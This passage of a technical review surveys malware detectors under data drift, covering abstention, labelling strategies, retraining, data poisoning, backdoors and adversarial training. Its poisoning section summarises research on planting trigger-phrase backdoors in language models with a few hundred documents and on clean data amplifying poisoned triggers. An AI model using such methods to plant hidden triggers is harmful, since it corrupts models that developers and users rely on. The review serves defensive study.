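2. Choose a nonconformity score α, which is higher the less an example resembles a given class. For a detector that draws a boundary between two classes, it could depend on which side of the boundary the example lies and how far away.
3. Compute α for each of the n calibration examples that belong to the class the model has predicted for the new input.
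4. Compute α for the new input, and from it the p-value

p = (number of calibration examples in the class with a score of at least α) / n

5. Accept the prediction if p is at or above a threshold for that class, and otherwise set the input aside.

Suppose the model calls a file benign, but only 4 of 200 benign calibration files are at least as unusual as this one. The p-value is 4/200, or 0.02, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the file goes to quarantine. A low p-value means the file would be unusual for a benign file. It is not the probability that the file is benign.

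The calibration examples could have improved the model if used for training. Transcendent can therefore split the labelled data into five parts and use each in turn for calibration, then take a majority vote on the label and the median of the p-values.

If new inputs came from the same distribution as the calibration set, a threshold of 0.05 would reject about 5% of correctly classified inputs. Under drift, this rate is no longer assured, and Transcendent's developers reported rejecting more inputs than they had planned. In their experiments, they used labelled data to choose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted inputs while rejecting less than 15%.

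Herzog and colleagues tested the p-values without that help. Without using labels, they chose each month's threshold so that it would have put aside an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. This target averaged 11.7% of new apps. The best version of Transcendent put aside 11.4% and raised F1 from 0.38 to 0.45 on the rest. But for nine of the 16 combinations of detector and doubt score in the study, abstention lowered F1 on the accepted apps, often by a lot.

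Setting aside uncertain detections can lower F1 even when it removes errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector flags 60 apps, 40 of them correctly. Its F1 is 2 × 40 / (60 + 100) = 0.50. It then sets aside 30 apps that it had flagged with little confidence, 20 of which are malicious. It now flags 30 apps, 20 of them correctly, and 80 malicious apps remain among the apps it still classifies. F1 falls to 2 × 20 / (30 + 80) = 0.36, even though there are ten fewer false alarms. The detector misses the same 60 malicious apps in both cases.

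A lower F1 on accepted apps does not necessarily mean that the whole system is worse. The 20 malicious apps are in quarantine, where an analyst may well identify them. The missed malware is more serious because nobody has a reason to look at it. In Herzog and colleagues' test, none of the doubt scores placed more than about 31% of a month's errors among the 400 apps it rated most doubtful, while 400 apps chosen at random would have included 12%. An analyst who checked only the apps rated most doubtful would therefore have missed more than two thirds of the errors.

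The workload was also hard to control. One doubt score quarantined an average of 23.6% of apps, twice the target, even though Herzog and colleagues recalibrated it every month. Most other scores quarantined fewer apps than planned, and almost all of these fell further below the target over time.

### Choosing which labels to buy

Active learning uses a limited labelling budget on the inputs expected to improve the model most. The usual method is uncertainty sampling, which Pendlebury and colleagues used for the results in the table above. At the end of each month, analysts label the new files with the most uncertain predictions, as many as the budget allows, and the model is retrained with those files included.

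Analysts can label only a small fraction of the incoming data. Kuppa and Le-Khac give the example of a web security service that receives over a million samples a day, where labelling even 0.01% of them would take analysts eight hours.

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023), Chen, Ding and Wagner tried to find a better way to choose which apps analysts should review first. Their method trains an encoder, a network that maps each app to a point, so that apps of the same class lie close together and members of the same malware family lie even closer. It then gives each new app a score, called a pseudo-loss, that is higher when the app's predicted label fits poorly with the labels of its nearest neighbours in the training set. For example, an app that the model calls benign but that lies among known malware gets a high score and goes to the analysts first.

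The labels improve accuracy more on some datasets than on others. Herzog and colleagues ran a version of this detector on an older collection from AndroZoo, where F1 rose from 0.75 with 50 labels a month to 0.85 with 400. On Hypercube, F1 was only 0.39 with 400 labels a month. The Hypercube runs used ordinary uncertainty to choose which samples to label, so they do not fully test Chen and colleagues' method.

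These results show that a score can be good for choosing which apps to label but poor for choosing which to quarantine. With the same predictions, the 400 apps ranked most doubtful by ordinary uncertainty contained 27% of the errors, compared with 17% for the pseudo-loss. Yet abstaining based on ordinary uncertainty lowered F1 from 0.39 to 0.26, while abstaining based on the pseudo-loss raised it to 0.43. Part of the difference is that the pseudo-loss set aside more apps, 16% instead of 10%. A defender who uses one score for both jobs may have to accept a worse choice of apps to label or a worse quarantine.

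### Letting the model label its own data

Self-labelling needs no analysts. The model classifies new inputs, treats its most confident answers as correct, and trains on them. MORPH, which Berruz Chungata and colleagues describe as a way to adapt neural networks to drift, uses such pseudo-labels.

Retraining a detector on its own confident predictions works if changes are gradual and those predictions are right. An app slightly different from known malware gets the correct label, and after retraining the model can detect one that differs a little more. But if 100 apps from a new malware family arrive and the model labels 80 of them benign with high confidence, it will train on 80 wrong labels and become more likely to classify the family as benign. No one notices the errors, because the method is meant to avoid the need for people to label apps.

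The results on Hypercube suggest that this is a serious risk. Herzog and colleagues found that a typical detector got about 8% of all its predictions wrong. Among the 1% of predictions that DRMD was most confident about, 13% were wrong, and 17% were wrong when confidence was measured by CADE's distance score. DeepDrebin's confidence was more useful, with errors in 3.9% of the most confident quarter of its predictions. Self-labelling would save labelling effort in each case, but with DRMD and CADE the first labels would be wrong more often than the model's predictions overall. Herzog and colleagues did not train on these labels, so it is unknown how quickly the errors would build up.

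### Retraining only when the data change

Retraining every month takes computing time and new labels. The alternative is to run a drift test on each new batch of data and retrain only if the test detects a change. Berruz Chungata and colleagues (August 2026) compared three schedules: never retraining, retraining at regular intervals, and retraining when a test detected drift. They ran 400 experiments, trying four kinds of model and each of three drift tests on 20 combinations of malware families.

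Retraining after detected drift was much more accurate than never retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than retraining at regular intervals, and it required fewer retrainings. Of the three tests, the one-class support vector machine generally gave the best results. The saving was measured in retrainings, but a defender who retrains less often can also buy fewer labels. None of the schedules sets any inputs aside, so the model must still classify every file that arrives before the next retraining.

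These experiments concern telling malware families apart, which is a different task from detecting malware. A new family that closely resembles benign software might not shift the overall distribution enough to trigger a test. Hypercube also suggests that having few labels limits what any retraining schedule can achieve, since every detector's performance there declined despite monthly retraining.

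Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that VirusTotal's verdicts take about a year to settle. A model retrained on last month's verdicts will therefore learn some mistakes, but waiting for better labels delays the response to new malware. Haque and colleagues compared old and current verdicts for their malicious apps and found that 5.2% of the apps from 2017 were now labeled benign, though in most years the share was below 1%.

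Retraining only on recent files takes fewer resources, but it can make a model less accurate on older ones. Haque and colleagues describe this as a common failure, and it is serious because old malware still circulates. Keeping a sample of older files in the training set reduces the loss of accuracy.

The retraining schedule also matters to anyone who wants to influence the model. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe an attacker who controls some of the sensors in an industrial plant and changes their readings too slowly to trigger the intrusion detector or the drift test. The system records the false readings as normal and later trains on them.

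## Does learning from new data give attackers a way in?

A malware detector has to keep learning from new files or it soon misses new malware, and attackers can supply those files. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) write in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that security vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs, so many of them rely on threat feeds such as VirusTotal, to which anyone can submit a file. Vendors can add programs they have vetted themselves, but only in small numbers.

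According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and revise them until no product raises an alarm. A version that passes may enter a training set labeled as benign, at least until later scans correct the label.

Correctly labelled malware does no damage in a training set, even though attackers wrote it. To poison the model, an attacker has to plant examples that teach it something false. People who submit files to a threat feed cannot choose the labels, so the most realistic form is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker submits benign files that carry some extra feature. The 2022 industry survey found that reports of deliberate poisoning are rare.

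### What poisoning can achieve

Some attackers want to make the whole model less accurate so that its owner stops trusting it. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests from 2004 in which researchers added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages.

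Targeted poisoning changes how a model classifies one chosen input and leaves the rest alone. A criminal could use it to keep a single malicious file from being detected. Nelson and colleagues used a similar attack to stop victims from receiving particular legitimate emails, which someone might do to block a competitor's offer.

A backdoor protects any number of files, including ones the attacker has not written yet. The model works normally on files without the trigger, so ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor.

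### How much corruption any learner can tolerate

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. Suppose that an adversary controls a share β of the training examples and that the learner must get its error below ε on both malicious and benign inputs. For all but trivial learning problems, no algorithm can guarantee this if

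β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error of 1%, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%. One corrupted example in 101 is enough to rule out the guarantee.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. In the first, a rare kind of program, P, makes up 1% of malware, and another rare kind, Q, makes up 1% of benign software. In the second, P and Q change places. The training set has 10,100 examples labelled malicious and 10,100 labelled benign, and the attacker controls 100 of each.

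In the first situation, the genuine examples include 100 of P labelled malicious and 100 of Q labelled benign, and the attacker adds 100 of each with the opposite label. In the second situation, the genuine examples have the labels the attacker used in the first, and the attacker adds the genuine ones from the first. Either way, the training data contains 100 examples of P and 100 of Q under each label. However the learner classifies P, it is wrong in one of the two situations, and there it misclassifies at least 1% of malware or 1% of benign software.

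More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds for any sample size. Random labelling mistakes do much less harm. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can learn to any accuracy as long as the rate of random mistakes stays below one half.

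Kearns and Li also showed that the limit is roughly right. If the corrupted share is below ε/4, a rule that disagrees with the fewest examples in a large enough sample will very probably have an error below ε. Finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

A learner that sees only one class can tolerate far less corrupted data than one that sees both. For rules that require a particular combination of n yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li proved that the corrupted share of examples must stay below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error rate. With 101 features and a target error rate of 1%, the limit is one example in 10,000. An intrusion detector that learns only from normal traffic could face a similar problem.

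The bound is pessimistic about threat feeds in one respect, because its proof assumes an adversary who attaches false labels. But it concerns average error, and a backdoor can help an attacker without changing that average.

### Backdoors in malware classifiers

Severi and colleagues planted clean-label backdoors in models trained on EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024. They used a tool that estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's decisions to choose a set of feature values as a watermark. They put the watermark into 6,000 benign files, 1% of the training set. If every file with the watermark is benign, a model may learn to treat the watermark as a sign of benign software, so the attacker then adds it to malware.

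When the researchers could set any eight of the 2,351 features freely, over 97% of the watermarked malware got past a model made of decision trees. In real programs, however, the researchers' editing tool could change only 17 features independently. When they ran samples of the edited malware in a sandbox, 61–66% still behaved maliciously.

With those 17 features, the researchers compared a watermark made of rare values with one that copied combinations common in benign files. They then tried to clean the training data with an isolation forest, a method that looks for unusual points:

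| Model and watermark | Watermarked malware caught after poisoning | Poisoned files removed, of 6,000 | Watermarked malware caught after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, rare values | 59.4% | 6,000 | 99.2% |
| Decision trees, common values | 83.2% | 204 | 83.7% |
| Neural network, rare values | 41.0% | 6,000 | 99.99% |
| Neural network, common values | 84.6% | 175 | 80.3% |

The cleaning also removed about 9,000 to 14,500 benign files, which a vendor with 300,000 could probably spare. It worked on the rare values only because the defenders restricted it to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

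The common values were much harder to find, but they protected only about one malicious file in six. Another cleaning method raised the neural network's detection rate for this malware from 84.6% to 96.9%, but lowered the decision trees' detection rate from 83.2% to 79.3%. A defender who doesn't know which watermark to expect has no clear best choice.

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that is harder to find because its trigger works mainly in combination with features shared by one malware author's programs. This still serves the attacker, who has little reason to protect anyone else's malware. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 Android apps. Across ten malware families, 74–98% of the target family's apps then evaded a neural network that had detected them before. In tests with code that can be inserted into real apps, the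 rate was 79–93% for three families.

The researchers looked for the backdoor with a method that trains thousands of practice models, half of them with random backdoors, and learns to tell the two halves apart. They scored it by the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method scored at most 0.557 on the narrow attack and 0.960 on an ordinary backdoor on the same Android data, so the narrow design seems to make the backdoor harder to detect. It scored 0.919 on Severi and colleagues' attack, but comparing that with the narrow attack is unfair because Severi and colleagues' attack poisoned 4% of a Windows training set.

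Depending on the family, the trigger also protected between 9% and 66% of other authors' malware. Yang, Chen and colleagues mixed old and new apps at random to keep drift out of the experiment, so it is unknown how long such a backdoor would keep working as malware changes and the vendor retrains.

### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Language models learn from much more data than malware detectors do. This might protect them if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, as earlier work assumed. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

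Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, an attacker would have had to plant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

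The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests.

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that commercial models receive later. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

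Adding clean data can also strengthen a poisoning attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

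Clarke and colleagues suggest that in the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training tends to attribute the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task is not the cause, which leaves the trigger. Their simple model predicts how much of the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is present:

L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) ]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to tie the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and n_p = 5,000, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the near match with 72% is not evidence for the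 formula.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, which is closer to a malware detector. The poison was 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label 7. The classifier classified 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7s. After the researchers added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5%.

These models were small, and the poison was purpose-built. But a vendor who tests each new batch of data by training a model on it alone could approve a poisoned batch, then activate the poison by mixing that batch with good data.

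### Tracing the data and limiting each example's influence

If cleaning is unreliable, a defender can look more closely at provenance, the record of where each example came from and when. A vendor could trust its own vetted files more than a public feed, or cap how many files one account may contribute. But vetted files are too few to train on alone, and an attacker can open many accounts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data, since these could act as triggers, but they have not tested this.

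A different approach is to accept that some poison will get in and limit what it can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, trained many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote. It works as follows:

1. Compute a number between 1 and k from the content of each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. The assignment doesn't depend on any other example.
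2. Train one model on each part, with a procedure that always gives the same result on the same data.
3. For a new input, return the answer that most models give.

An example that the attacker adds affects only one part, so it can change only one vote. Changing a vote lowers the winner's lead by two. If the winning answer has v₁ votes and the other has v₂, the attacker therefore cannot overturn the result with r added or deleted examples as long as

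r < (v₁ − v₂) / 2

If 1,001 models vote 600 to 401, adding or deleting up to 99 training examples cannot change the answer. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one addition. This certificate covers changes to the training data and holds whatever the poisoned examples contain.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, with a condition that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The certificate ensures that poison cannot change the vote on a file containing the trigger. If the trigger would fool the models without any poison, the vote is already wrong, and the method does not protect against this ordinary form of evasion.

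Each model has less data to learn from, so the protection reduces accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against an attacker adding more than 500 images to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that are harder to classify, they certified at least half against only nine added images.

Malware detectors would need many models. To withstand the 6,000 poisoned files in Severi and colleagues' experiment, even a unanimous vote would need at least 12,001 models, each trained on about 50 files. Against the 100 apps in the narrow Android attack, 201 models trained on about 500 apps each would be enough. That is less impractical, but each model would still have far less data than detectors usually get.

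One improvement to partition and voting, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), uses each training example in several models. Much larger gains may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of N examples can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. If that is true, partition and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible.

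Retraining also lets an attacker contribute a little poisoned data every month. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) therefore limits each model to data from a certain period. Suppose that twelve models each learn from one month of the past year and vote 10 to 2. An attack that lasted three months can change at most three votes, however many files the attacker submitted, so the majority would still win by at least 7 to 5. The defense relies on arrival dates, which an attacker cannot easily backdate. But it also gives a vote to models trained on old data, and those are the most likely to miss new malware.

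### Can a detector adapt to drift and resist attack?

Methods that help a detector keep up with drift can give attackers new targets. *ADAPT* (2025), which lets a detector label its own new data, warns that attackers could plant files that make the detector reinforce its mistakes, and leaves defences to future work. Attackers can also target a separate model that monitors for drift. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors, so testing the classifier alone is not enough.

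The most detailed study of evasion against a drift-adaptive detector is *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, by Li, Akil and Bertino. They examined AdvDA, a detector that turns each Windows program into an image and needs only a few new labels each month. One network, the encoder, reduces the image to a list of features. A second network classifies the features as malicious or benign, and a third tries to tell whether they came from an old file or a new one. The encoder and classifier train to minimise

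error on old files + λ₁ × error on new files + λ₂ × success of the third network

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. If the third network cannot distinguish old files from new ones, they look alike to the classifier, and what it learned from many old labels should also apply to the new files. The old malware dated from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, the detector received 500 newly labelled files, and the researchers tested it on files from the following month.

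They attacked it in two ways. The first attack was PGD with full access to the model, changing each pixel by at most 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255. The second, MalGuise, altered the programs themselves by rerouting some function calls through added code that has no effect. It saw only the detector's confidence scores. As a defence, the researchers trained the detector further on attacked files:

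| Extra training | PGD success, up to 2 levels | PGD success, up to 8 levels | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD (2 levels), old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against one attack did not reliably protect the detector from the other. It also did not protect well against a stronger version of the same attack, since PGD with larger changes still succeeded 75.9% of the time. Training on those larger changes cut the success rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

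The benefit of attacking the old training files as well as the new ones depended on the attack method. It helped a great deal with PGD, which still succeeded 28.6% of the time when the detector trained on attacked new files alone. With MalGuise, it improved robustness by two percentage points but reduced the detector's ability to catch ordinary malware by more than half. Li and colleagues think this is because MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so the altered old files resemble neither ordinary old files nor new ones.

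MalGuise is the more realistic attack because it produces working programs. Its low success rate against the undefended detector seems to be due more to the detector than to the attack, which succeeded over 90% of the time against a different model. All of these success rates may be too low, because the researchers attacked only malware that every version of the detector had caught unmodified, which favours samples that are easy to detect.

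Li and colleagues propose running two models, each hardened against a different attack, and flagging a file if either model flags it. They have not tested this combination, which would also raise a false alarm whenever either model did.

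## How well does training against attacks work?

A defender who expects attacks can train the detector on them. Dalvi and colleagues (2004) proposed this for spam in *Adversarial Classification*, which treats detection as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message has some drawback for the spammer, who makes changes only when the benefit of getting the message through outweighs the drawbacks. Dalvi and colleagues worked out the spammer's best changes against an ordinary filter, then built a filter to counter exactly those changes. It did much better than the ordinary filter in their experiments.

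A spammer can respond to the new filter too. Later work therefore assumes that the defender chooses a model first, and that the attacker then inspects it and picks the worst permitted change. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the defender looks for

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

This is the robust risk, minimised over all models of a given kind. It no longer includes the spammer's costs. The attacker can make any change inside A(x) and none outside it, so the best model depends on A(x). If the attacker can only add text, the best of the three toy detectors that each use one clue is the one that looks for known bad servers. If the attacker can also rent a new server, the best is the one that looks for programs encrypting many documents.

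### The training loop and its cost

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow the usual procedure for images:

1. Take a small batch of labelled images.
2. Attack each one with ten steps of PGD against the current model.
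3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust θ slightly to reduce that loss.
5. Move on to the next batch and attack again, since changes that fooled the old θ may not fool the new one.

Many developers also include unaltered examples, so that the model does not lose too much ordinary accuracy. They then minimise

λ × (loss on attacked examples) + (1 − λ) × (loss on unaltered examples)

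with λ commonly set to 0.5.

The ten attack steps mean that each round of training takes nine times as much computation as usual. Developers often use fewer steps on larger images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used three steps per image and trained most of its models for 300 passes through ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. Each of those models required more than a billion attack steps.

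Training with one-step attacks takes even less compute, but it can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained with a plain one-step attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, classified 84.89% of unaltered test images correctly but 0.00% of attacked ones. Such networks typically withstand the one-step attack but nothing stronger, so a developer who tested with the same attack might think the training had worked. A modified one-step method from the same paper avoided this failure and classified 42.43% of attacked images correctly.

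### Results on images

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy. It tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 models with ordinary ones. The most robust model on each benchmark scored as follows, where clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered images:

| Benchmark | Permitted change | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
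|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per pixel | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | total size 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per pixel | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The newest models in the ranking date from 2024, and robustness improved slowly up to then. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network kept about 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small, simple photographs, when PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255. By 2024, the best model still misclassified a quarter of the photographs under attack.

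Much of the recent gain came from more data and computing power. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million images made by a generative model. Their largest run used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations and raised the best robust accuracy from 71.07% to 73.71%. They also found that earlier models were too large and trained on too little data. A network less than a third the size of an earlier record holder, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one percentage point higher.

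Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted curves to their training runs to predict how much more resources would improve accuracy under attack. The curves level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. This estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and assumes present methods, so the exact figures are very uncertain, but it suggests that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

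Part of that ceiling comes from a fault in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong and judged 727 to be invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. The true class of these images had changed, so they are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. Without them, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49%. The same correction does not apply to malware detectors, because an altered program that still does its harm is still malware.

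### Results on malware and spam

For programs, making the training examples takes the most resources. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) started with a neural network that reads a program's bytes directly and caught 96% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate. They attacked it in three ways that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged. With full access to the model, attacks that replaced instructions with equivalent ones succeeded 26% of the time, attacks that moved blocks of code 90%, and attacks that appended bytes that never run 84%.

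Replacing instructions took an average of 4,424 seconds per program. At that speed, making the examples for one pass through the training data would have taken 31 years. Lucas and colleagues cut this to between one and ten days by speeding up the attack software, stopping each attack early and running more than 140 processes in parallel. Training on attacks stopped after at most ten rounds still gave good protection against attacks that ran for 200.

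Training against the code-moving attack worked better when the changes were chosen to mislead the model. Training on code moved at random cut the attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while training on code moved using the gradient cut it to 13%. The best models reduced the success rates of the three attacks to 6%, 5% and 30%, but each figure comes from a model trained against that same attack.

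A determined attacker would try the other attacks too. Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, therefore judged each model by the most successful of seven attacks, made up of the same three methods with different limits on file size:

| What the model trained on | Success of the strongest attack | Malware caught at 0.1% false positives | Computing time |
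|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered programs | 99% | 96% | – |
| Replaced instructions | 94% | 96% | 341 days |
| Moved code | 71% | 93% | 117 days |
| Appended bytes | 80% | 87% | 6 days |
| All three attacks | 33% | 91% | 173 days |
| GreedyBlock | 17% | 96% | 11 days |

GreedyBlock, the new method, overwrites blocks of bytes in some training files with values that mislead the model, whether or not the program would still run. It takes so little computation because it does not have to keep the programs working. It also hides random parts of the input so that the model cannot rely on a few bytes.

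The result is impressive but probably slightly overstated. Lucas, Lin and colleagues trained 375 versions with different settings and reported the most robust one, using the same 100 malicious files to choose it and to score it. The 11-day figure excludes the several months it took to attack all the versions. The false positive rate is also less certain than it looks, because a rate of 0.1% on the test set's 13,926 benign files means only about 14 false alarms.

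Any claim of robustness needs a false positive rate beside it, because a detector that flags everything can't be evaded. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) found that adversarial training tended to reduce misses but raise false alarms. The suggested reason is that the attacks used in training only try to make malware look benign, so the model becomes more likely to label files as malicious. To guard against this, the Android malware contest described in *DeepTrust* excludes any detector with a false positive rate above 1% before testing its robustness. That limit is still ten times the rate Lucas and colleagues used.

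When Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained a detector on files with larger amounts of appended data, the share of malware it caught at a fixed false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 96% to 17%. Attacks then succeeded more often, because malware no longer had to look very benign to fall below the detection threshold.

Protection against unfamiliar attacks varies widely. Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained a model on all three attacks, then tested it on a separate collection of program changes, such as renaming or adding sections. It caught 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original model. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, training the detector against either PGD or MalGuise did not protect it from the other. Those two attacks have little in common, whereas moving code and appending bytes both insert blocks of misleading bytes.

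Variety in the training attacks seems to help. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on examples from an attacker program that was still learning and therefore tried many different approaches. This training protected better against an unfamiliar attacker than training on attacks optimised separately for each app. Training on the varied examples lowered detection at first but slightly improved most detectors' performance as apps changed over time.

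Training against a weak attack may achieve very little, no matter how long the training lasts. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computation was needed to reduce a strong attack's success rate on spam classifiers to 10%, while keeping ordinary accuracy within two points of its starting value. The classifiers were language models of several sizes, and the larger ones needed less computation relative to their original training. When the training used a weaker attack based on random text, no model reached the target.

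### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which it does. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and is −y otherwise.
- Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

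A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but with η = 0.1 and 1,000 weak features, the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.2, cannot reverse the strong feature but can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any model with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

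robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

If the strong feature matches the correct label 95% of the time (p = 0.95), a model that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. To do better, a model has to predict against the strong feature when the weak features indicate a different label, and the attacker can always change the weak features so that they do. A model that is 99% accurate without an attack can have a robust accuracy of at most 0.01 × (0.95 / 0.05), or 19%.

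More data would not help here, since the bound holds even for a model built with perfect knowledge of the distribution. Real tasks may differ from this one. Most small changes to a photograph hardly affect people, which suggests that a rule both accurate and robust exists for images. Models might lose accuracy because they have too few examples to learn that rule. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They had a model label 500,000 extra images, used them in adversarial training, and beat the best earlier robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than five percentage points.

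Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary models on clean data, but the gap has narrowed. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models from 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.56%, 25 points below the best ordinary model at the time. Models from 2024 averaged 77.35%, and the gap was under 14 points. The gap exists partly because the best ordinary models use better designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models' average clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.4 points each.

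These comparisons are not controlled experiments. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, the ordinary counterpart was only similar in design, and the accuracies came from papers with different training methods. Still, the accuracy gap shrinks as training improves, so the task itself cannot account for all of it. GreedyBlock's detection rate also stayed at 96%, so the loss of accuracy in malware detection may be small for some sets of attacks. Nobody has shown that the loss can be zero when a model must resist every change that leaves a program working.

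### Defences that failed when others tested them

Many researchers looked for defences that need less computation than adversarial training, such as cleaning each image before classifying it or adding a second model to reject attacked images. Most of these defences did well in their developers' tests but failed when other researchers tested them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence rarely counts as a research contribution any more, so researchers tend to publish attacks that break several at once.

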